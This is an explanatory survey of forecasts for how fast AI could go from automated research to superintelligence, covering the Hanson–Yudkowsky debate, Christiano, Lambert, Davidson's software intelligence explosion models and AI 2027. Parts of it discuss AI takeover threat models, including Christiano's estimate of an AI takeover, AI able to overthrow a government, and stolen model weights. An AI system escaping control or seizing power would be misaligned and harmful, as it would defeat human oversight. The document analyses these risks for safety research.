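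Yudkowsky objected that farming and industry were the wrong precedents because neither improved the human brain. He thought the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence were better comparisons. Hanson questioned using two such remote events as the reference class. He also guessed that an AI going from unimportant to world-dominating in a week would have to grow by twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings, which means doubling its ability about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky's position, as he restated it soon afterwards, didn't require the takeover to happen within a week.

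Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it, again citing the small differences between human and chimpanzee brains, and Hanson argued against it. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

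In his summary of the evening, Hanson reduced the dispute to the size of the undiscovered insights about thinking in general. If there are many powerful ones, and only a redesigned mind can use them, then a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does. If most progress comes in small pieces, no team gets that kind of lead. The size of insights affects both how fast the change happens and how much of it happens within one project, but a fast change need not be confined to one project. In Hanson's own forecast, the economy doubles within weeks and no single project owns it.

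### Christiano's four-year doubling

By 2018 Paul Christiano had become the best-known defender of the gradual view in AI safety. His essay "Takeoff Speeds" from that year gave the view a testable definition, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output currently doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

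His main reason was that anyone who can build a very powerful system could have built a slightly weaker one a little earlier, and the weaker one would already be valuable. AI should therefore transform the economy before it becomes superintelligent, so he argued that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He also answered the chimpanzee argument. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology or passing on knowledge, so a modest change in what it selected for could produce a great leap. AI companies, by contrast, already work as hard as they can on the abilities that make money, and have probably not missed such an easy gain.

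Christiano's definition is based on the economy, but the self-improvement step happens largely inside AI companies. A laboratory might go from automated research to superintelligence in a year while the rest of the economy hardly changed, and this would show up in his measure only afterwards.

Christiano now considers a short step quite likely. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he wrote that automated AI research could very soon cause a very rapid acceleration. His forecast for full automation of AI research was extremely uncertain, ranging from several months to several years.

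In November Christiano went further, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes him on how urgent it is to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is "three months or six months or 12 months" away. The same month, in the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*).

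These forecasts predict when superintelligence arrives, which limits the length of the step but doesn't directly give it. If AI research is still months from full automation and superintelligence follows within the year, the time between the two must be less than a year. By his 2018 definition, some of these futures would also be fast takeoffs. World output has grown by only about 3% a year lately, so no four-year doubling can finish by the end of 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and doubled output within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. If factories, laws and cautious customers held the economy back for several years, the takeoff could still count as slow.

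One of his reasons is that in October 2026 AI produced a burst of mathematical results that, in his view, surpassed the previous decade's. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he asked the Toronto audience to imagine the same thing in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment, because AI companies want to automate it.

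Christiano has also changed his emphasis on leaks. Hanson thought leaks would stop any one project from dominating. Christiano agrees that secrets leak but regards this as a danger. If a company reached superintelligence and delayed using it for safety reasons, another country might steal the system, so the company would find it very hard to slow down. He wants laboratories to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research.

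### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how developers train language models, still defends a version of the gradual view, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the usual argument for accelerating self-improvement into three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves, that each model brings larger gains than the last, and that the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. In March 2026 Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress and very useful AI research assistants. But he thought friction would undermine all three assumptions, so that in retrospect progress would look more linear than exponential.

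Lambert's first source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments on its own to lower a model's test loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful to its users. The best researchers get many methods to work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in post-training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also expects agents to duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. Economists call this effect the parallel penalty.

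His more general argument is that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called this the "complexity brake". Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since. This is a rather weak comparison. The world economy grew faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth despite the fall in patents per person, partly because many more people worked on research. In an automated laboratory, the research workforce can grow much faster than any human population.

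Friction could slow the loop by a constant factor, or it could make growth fade over time. Suppose that without any losses AI ability would double every eight months. If duplicated work and failed experiments waste four fifths of every gain, ability doubles every forty months, which is five times slower but still exponential. Growth fades only if the wasted share rises as the system grows. If useful research increases only with the square root of ability, for instance, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. Lambert argues that more agents and computing power bring more loss and repetition, but he gives no figure for how quickly the losses rise, and better agents might also repeat each other's work less. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

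Like Lambert, the futurist Ramez Naam argued a sceptical case in September (Naam (2026), *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*). In November the researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would happen before 2029 and produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Still, the two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that the world needs a plan either way (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

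The friction had not absorbed all the gains by the autumn of 2026. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One would expect a twofold speedup early on whether the losses from friction stay constant or grow until they stop the loop.

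## The software intelligence explosion view: years of progress in months

Each gain in AI ability adds to the automated research workforce but also leaves it with harder problems. Whether the harder problems only slow self-improvement or eventually stop it depends on which effect grows faster. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has been modeling these two effects since 2023, with several co-authors. His recent models describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. They typically predict several years of progress in one year.

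### The 2023 model of the whole economy

The first model covered the wider economy as well as the self-improvement step. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He took the gap in effective compute needed to train the two and divided it by the rate at which effective compute grows through bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. He guessed that the gap was four orders of magnitude, but thought anything from one to eight plausible.

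He estimated that if people did all the research, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition would take eight years. He then let AI take over research tasks as it became capable of them. If AI can do half the tasks in a project, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half and finish twice as much. They may finish up to eight times as much if plentiful AI work on the first half partly makes up for the shortage of people on the second. With this feedback and some further detail, his best guess fell to five years.

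Davidson was uncertain about every input, so he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculates the result, to show how often each outcome occurs. The median was about three years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. For AI and chip research alone, the median was 4.3 years, because AI would probably pass the 20% mark in research well before it did in the rest of the economy.

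The report covered the self-improvement step only briefly. Davidson guessed that AI would go from matching human professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. His main reason was that such AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. He also estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The later models center on this kind of ratio.

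### The loop with chips held fixed

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson leave growth in chips and budgets out of the calculation. They measure time from the full automation of AI research and hold hardware fixed after that. The assumption is conservative, because companies would in reality keep buying chips, and it isolates the fastest feedback loop. A better chip has to be manufactured before it can help, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, a better AI system can join the research almost immediately.

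The workforce in this loop is large because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips for one leading training run could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of the finished model, rising to many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues now estimate that a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

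This holds only if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. The first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected efficiency gains to remove this handicap soon after full automation. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025 and guessed that automation would cut this to a month or two.

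To show what could happen next, they imagined a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last.

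If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5 and so on), the AIs finish the first three in 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of AIs writing papers doubles each time while the number of papers needed less than doubles.

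### The doubling-time rule

The returns to software research, written *r*, measure this contest. *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Two hundred people working for a year add twice as much to that effort as one hundred. Software improves when models get smarter as well as when they need less compute. An improvement counts as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the model would.

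The rule for how quickly progress accelerates follows from the definition in a few steps. If doubling the total effort doubles software *r* times, then one doubling of software needs the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the AIs doing the work are themselves software, so there are now effectively twice as many of them, and they get through it twice as fast. Dividing by two gives:

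time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* = 1, the two effects cancel and software doubles at regular intervals. The intervals shrink when *r* is above 1 and grow when it is below 1. In the example with papers, *r* is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and software improves by six orders of magnitude, which is about twenty doublings.

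| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | All 20 doublings | The 20th doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 90 years | about 24 years |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 8 months | about 3 days |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 3.4 months | about 1 hour |

Small differences in *r* greatly affect total progress but have much less effect on the first few months. At *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings take just under ten months and make software 32 times as good. Eth and Davidson compared this, very roughly, with a year's growth in the capacity of leading AI systems when they wrote, including growth from new chips. So even self-improvement that later fades could begin with a year of rapid progress.

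An *r* of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence if nobody interfered. Eth and Davidson suggested that people might keep progress near that point by restricting AI research when it gets too fast and relaxing the limits when it slows, much as governments tightened and eased Covid lockdowns.

Accelerating growth of this kind has happened before. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the example of the world's population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because a larger population had more people inventing ways to produce food. They expect any such acceleration to end in an S-shaped curve as the system nears a limit. They put the chance that a loop could accelerate on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for AI that designs better chips, and 80% for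 robots that build chips. The loops' *r* values add together, so they put the chance of acceleration at about 90% if all three run at once. But the two hardware loops need physical production, so they may accelerate from a much slower start.

### Adding a start and an end

The rule doesn't specify how fast progress is at the moment of full automation or how far it can go. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025). Their simulation has three main parameters and a less important fourth, the parallel penalty.

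| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| *r* at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when the number of researchers doubles (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden defined full automation as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. But the copies would duplicate some of each other's work and have to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Under a simple formula for research output, the faster thinking speeds up software progress 5.5 times and the extra researchers speed it up another 2.8 times, for a total of 15 times.

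Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave answers equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for the total, and 28 times when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI would already have made many of the easy improvements.

They started with an *r* of 1.4, measured in image recognition. They raised it to about 4 because better software also makes models smarter, then cut it to 1.2 because the supply of chips would be fixed and the easy gains would be partly used up.

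With the parallel penalty at its median *p* of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only about 23%, and each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one month, twenty doublings take about 9 months at *r* = 2 instead of 3.4, and about 15 months at *r* = 1.2 instead of 8. But at *r* = 0.7 they take about four and a half years instead of ninety. The penalty shortens this case because *r* is a ratio. If extra researchers add little and *r* is still 0.7, research must be getting harder only slowly. With both effects weak, the pace changes less with each doubling, whether it is rising or falling.

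Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about eleven days. At each step, their simulation doubles the software, adds the time taken, calculates the next doubling time, and lowers *r* by a fixed amount so that it reaches zero at the limit. At the median values, *r* falls from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after just under two orders of magnitude, and progress then slows down. The acceleration in this case is brief and mild, and most of the speed comes from the initial speed-up.

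### The results and what drives them

Davidson and Houlden drew values from these ranges many times and counted how often a run produced a given amount of progress within a given period.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Half of that progress came from extra computation, which the simulation leaves out, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

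The 60% estimate depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up, which is a judgement about how much 900 times the labour helps when experiment compute stays the same. Fitting six years of software progress into one year requires software research to run six times as fast as before on average. About 60% of the values in the assumed range for the initial speed-up are above six, so the estimate would be roughly the same even if research did not accelerate further. Anyone who thinks the initial speed-up would be threefold should expect three years of progress in one only if *r* is well above 1.

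Fitting ten years of progress into one is much more demanding. Software research would have to run twenty times as fast, and only about a sixth of runs start at that pace. In four runs out of ten, software reaches its limit after less than ten years' worth of progress, so no speed would be enough. Davidson and Houlden concluded that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than now and might be more than ten times faster. They thought progress thirty times faster would take a major change in how people build AI.

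Three years of progress separate GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, from ChatGPT, and about three more separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. After full automation, progress would start from AI that already matches leading researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what six years of progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute, might produce. A company with 30,000 expert-level AIs that think 30 times as fast as people could end up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people and are far more able than any human expert.

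Davidson and Houlden tested two variations. Accounting for retraining time changed the results by only a percentage point or two. Letting AI speed up research gradually in the years before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, probably because this version starts further from the limits and with a higher *r*.

They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned of "garbage in, garbage out". It represents everything AI can do with one number and doesn't describe how AIs would make any particular improvement. It also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep helping as much as it has in the past, which may be too optimistic if developers must spend more and more computation on generating training data. The smooth curves leave out the possibilities that a new kind of AI improves much faster or that present methods stop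 working soon after full automation, so they expected to have underestimated the chances of both very fast and very slow outcomes.

Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, made a simpler calculation in 2026. If *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

### How far software can improve

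The distance to the limits is the least certain of the three parameters. Davidson and Houlden estimated it in two parts, beginning with the gap between AI training and human learning. A person's brain performs something like 10^24 FLOP by the time they have grown up and learned a profession. If the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, it learns ten thousand times less efficiently than a person. Davidson and Houlden put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

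Human learning is probably far from the limit too. There is no obvious reason why the first species clever enough to do science should be near the upper limit of intelligence. Davidson and Houlden listed seven ways to improve on human learning and guessed how much each could help.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
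| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain comes from applying to the brain a rule of thumb for language models, which is to train on about twenty tokens of text for every parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but, at one observation a second, takes in only about 10^9 observations in thirty years. If the rule held for brains, a network could match the brain's ability with ten thousand to a hundred thousand times less computation. But the brain works differently, so the rule may not apply to it.

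Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Critics objected that nothing in this reasoning supports the upper figures. They saw no reason why better teaching material could make learning 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or 3 million times, since the known laws of physics hardly limit the gain. Davidson accepted much of this criticism. He had obtained the figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess, and he agreed that the estimate for a better learning algorithm had especially little support.

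The historical evidence against very large gains is not strong either. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years, with no example of a much larger gain. But this measures how little computation developers need to reproduce an old ability. There may be more room to improve the abilities they can get from a fixed amount of computation, which is what matters after full automation.

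Davidson reran the simulation with the top of the beyond-human range raised from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, because few runs come near the limit that early. The chance of ten years in one rose by roughly ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years in four months went from about zero to about 10%. The claim that ten years in one is unlikely therefore depends partly on a guess about the limit. How *r* changes on the way to the limit is also a guess, since returns might worsen early on or hold up until software is almost as good as it can get.

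### Whether one number is enough

These models treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this logic enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He models capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) separately from efficiency (how much work it does per chip on those tasks).

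In this model, progress accelerates only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, with less computation for each.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are uncertain enough that either true value could be below 1. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Whether one occurs depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. Explosions occur in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. His 49% is very close to the 50% that Davidson and colleagues gave for the software loop, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates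 use the same kind of growth model and some of the same data.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a model in which AI improves only in efficiency gives something like a lower bound on growth, provided that its other assumptions hold. Such a model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour. AIs that could also make themselves more intelligent would choose whichever improvement was better at each stage.

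### Why months and not hours

The doubling rule can produce the very short times that Yudkowsky expected. At *r* = 2, the twentieth doubling takes an hour. If the rule held forever, software would become infinitely good less than three hours later, about 3.4 months after full automation. Yudkowsky's 1996 series also reached infinity, after four years. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen, because *r* has to fall as software nears its limits.

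The two views differ mostly because of how long they expect the first improvements to take. Yudkowsky's program benefits from each edit immediately, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from the speed at which thousands of people using many thousands of chips have improved AI. Even after an eightfold speed-up, a doubling would at first take about eleven days, so the twenty-four doublings in six years of software progress would take about nine months if the pace stayed the same.

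The feedback is also weaker than in the seed AI argument. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. With the parallel penalty included, the step takes months or a few years across a wide range of strengths. From a one-month start, six orders of magnitude take nine months if *r* is 2 and about four and a half years if *r* is 0.7.

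The last and shortest doublings are also doubtful, because unavoidable waiting limits this model just as it limits the 1996 series. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that ability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time, growth could still be faster than any exponential. If each doubling took a laboratory at least a week, the twenty doublings at *r* = 2 would take about six months instead of 3.4.

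Davidson and Houlden's forecast is therefore much slower than Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast, but it falls between the slowest and fastest recent ones. By their rough calculation, about one in five of their simulated explosions is faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* forecast relies less on *r* and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI.

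## The AI 2027 view: about a year from automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained this nine-month gap in *Takeoff Forecast*. They listed the abilities that AI would have to gain, guessed how long people would need to build each one without AI help, and calculated how much AI would shorten that time. Their median for getting from automated coding to superintelligence is about a year, assuming that coding is automated in March 2027 and that the company never trains with more computing power than it had then.

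### Four milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder, which can do all the programming in AI research. With 5% of its chips, a company could run thirty times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. People would still choose most of the experiments.

The superhuman AI researcher has the same advantage in speed and numbers and also matches the best human researcher in research taste. Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

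| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 |
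| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

A progress multiplier of 25 means the company's software research advances as much in one week as it would in 25 weeks without AI.

The AI 2027 story reaches superintelligence four months before the median forecast because the team had already settled the story's dates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that changing the story's pace would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it mainly explains the team's reasoning.

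### Nineteen years of work in under four months

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined that OpenBrain builds a superhuman AI researcher but has to reach the next milestone without using it. The same number of people keep working with the same chips, on problems that get harder as they go. The number of human-only years is how long they would take to reach the milestone.

Dividing by the multiplier is valid because, as Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast, the multiplier compares people and AI at the same stage of research, when both face equally hard problems. By the time the multiplier reaches 25, people working alone would be progressing more slowly than they do now, so research would move at less than 25 times today's pace.

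For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, the median is 19 human-only years. At a constant multiplier of 25, the work would take about nine months. At a constant 250, it would take four weeks. In the forecast the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, growing by about 13% with each human-only year completed. After *p* of these years it stands at 25 × 10^(*p*/19). Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives:

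time = 19 ÷ (25 × ln 10) × (1 − 1/10) ≈ 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months

This matches the simulation's median of 0.3 years. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months, and the second half takes less than a month because the multiplier has reached 79 by the midpoint.

The same formula gives about two months for the last gap, although the work would take humans alone 95 years. The first gap, from coder to researcher, has a simulated median of 0.3 years. The three medians add up to nine months, but the median for the whole stretch is thirteen months. Each gap could take many years longer than its median but at most a few months less, so the total tends to exceed the sum of the medians.

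### Where the numbers come from

The 19 years follow from an earlier guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that by the time a company could automate its median researcher, the world would have put about ten years of research into AI software, measured at the 2025 level of effort. They guessed that people would need another five years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which would raise the total by half, to 15 years.

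The calculation assumes that equal percentage increases in total effort bring equal gains in ability. Reaching the superintelligent researcher takes two more gains the size of the first step's, so total effort has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, an increase of about 19 years. If the first step had taken ten years instead of five, the increase would be 60 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the five years mostly by considering what a superhuman coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, it might need new training environments, which people could build in one to four years, or much more computation, which better algorithms would have to make feasible. Or it might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. They guessed that such an advance would take years but not decades, because researchers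 on game-playing AI had overcome many similar obstacles in the previous decade.

The estimate behind the multiplier of 25 started with a company whose researchers all work thirty times as fast. Each would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of thought, and small polls of researchers suggested that this would reduce the gain to about sevenfold. Having thirty times as many workers would multiply the gain by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher would multiply it by 2.5. The lack of variety among identical copies would then roughly halve it, to 26.

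A survey that Davidson's group had also used gave 24 after adjustment. The agreement provides only limited support because both calculations include the factor of 2.5, which comes from asking eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees whom the two men knew. A third method, multiplying a list of separate speed-ups, gave 417, but they gave this result little weight because it felt too high.

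The multiplier of 250 is also based on estimates from the same eight people. Their median answer was that a company with the research taste of its best employees would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with the taste of its median employees. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps up, which multiplies the pace of progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10.

These guesses imply a much stronger feedback loop than Davidson expected. Going from 10 years of effort to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it would raise the multiplier fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. The returns to software research, *r*, would then be about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2. They think Davidson relied too heavily on how much less compute it now takes to reproduce old abilities, which leaves out abilities that older methods could never have reached with any amount of compute. They note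 that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This example shows that such gaps exist, but not how much they should add to *r*.

### The range around a year

The 19-year estimate for human-only research has an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Most of this spread comes from the earlier guess of five years, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed a range of one to 25. Putting one year into the formula gives 2.3 years, and putting in 25 gives nearly 400. For the last gap, the interval is 2.4 years to a million. They thought the upper end was probably too high, though they found it conceivable that software progress would nearly stop without more chips.

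These ranges omit uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treated as certain. The forecasters' 90% interval for the multiplier of 25 was 8 to 139. If the multiplier started at 8 and still grew tenfold, the 19 years of work would take eleven months. If it started at 139 and grew by the same factor, the work would take less than three weeks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them put the same gap at 11.5 human-only years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected it to take one year of calendar time. This implies an average speed-up of about twelvefold, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply more than sixtyfold. The two groups' calendar estimates therefore differ threefold, even though they largely agree about how hard the research is.

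In December 2025 the two men added a disclaimer to the page saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They regretted this but considered it unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Objections to dividing human-only years

Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is how hard it is to ask anyone about human-only years. No research field has ever worked for 19 years on computers that didn't improve, let alone 95, so there is no record to compare the guesses with. The AI Futures Project has since described one part of the method as crude. The forecast took its rate of diminishing returns from the guess about the first gap, so a mistake in that guess also distorts the estimates for later gaps. The forecasters argue that judgement is better than nothing when data is lacking, which is a reasonable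 case for making the forecast but doesn't make the number more reliable.

Another common objection applies Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computer programs, to research. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this holds only if AI does the same research as people. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if it ran each one no faster than people do. The reply works as long as there is a lot of room to improve on human choices, and they think there is because the gap between median and top researchers is already large and shows no sign of narrowing near the top.

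Second Thoughts' blog post *When Decades Become Days* doubts the first multiplier. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and progress also depends on chips and data, so automating even 80% of engineers' work would speed up progress by much less than fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland, however, assumed that coding would go about a hundred times faster and got only a fivefold gain overall, mostly from better use of the company's chips.

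The post's more serious objection is that some work has to happen outside the laboratory. The self-driving car company Waymo rented a car park in San Francisco for its idle cars, which then honked at each other in the middle of the night. Its developers seem not to have foreseen this, and found out only by using the cars at scale. If a superintelligence has to learn business or biology in a similar way, some of the 95 human-only years are spent waiting for real-world results, and a faster researcher can't shorten that wait. At a multiplier of 2,000, a one-day wait loses as much progress as people alone would make in five and a half years.

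Lifland replied to Second Thoughts that judgement learned on large coding projects, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, should carry over to other fields. The forecast also includes some extra work to extend ability beyond AI research, about half as much as the jump from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher. Neither point deals with the wait itself. The objection is strongest against the final two months of the forecast, when the multiplier is highest and the AI has to become superhuman at everything.

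### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which calculates both when the step starts and how long it lasts. The model has three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The original version estimated its date from METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Someone using the model has to choose the time horizon at which coding counts as automated, and the model then converts it into the effective compute required.
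2. **Automating research taste.** AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments until it matches the best human researcher. This stage goes faster if the automated coder already has good taste, and slower if experiments have to wait for chips.
3. **The feedback phase.** AI does all the research, and its improving taste speeds up the next improvement. This continues until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

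In the model, a very fast takeoff comes mainly from better research taste. Better coding helps less and less once a company can program every experiment it has the chips to run, but an AI with twice the taste gets twice as much from each experiment.

Lifland told AXRP that research taste alone can make progress accelerate if *m* is greater than *β*. Here *m* is the number of tenfold gains in research taste that come with each tenfold gain in software efficiency, and *β* is the number of tenfold increases in total research effort needed to produce that gain in efficiency. Lifland's median values were 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, so each doubling of research speed would take 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) times as long as the last, or about 20% longer. This is the doubling-time rule that Davidson's group uses, with *r* at about 0.8.

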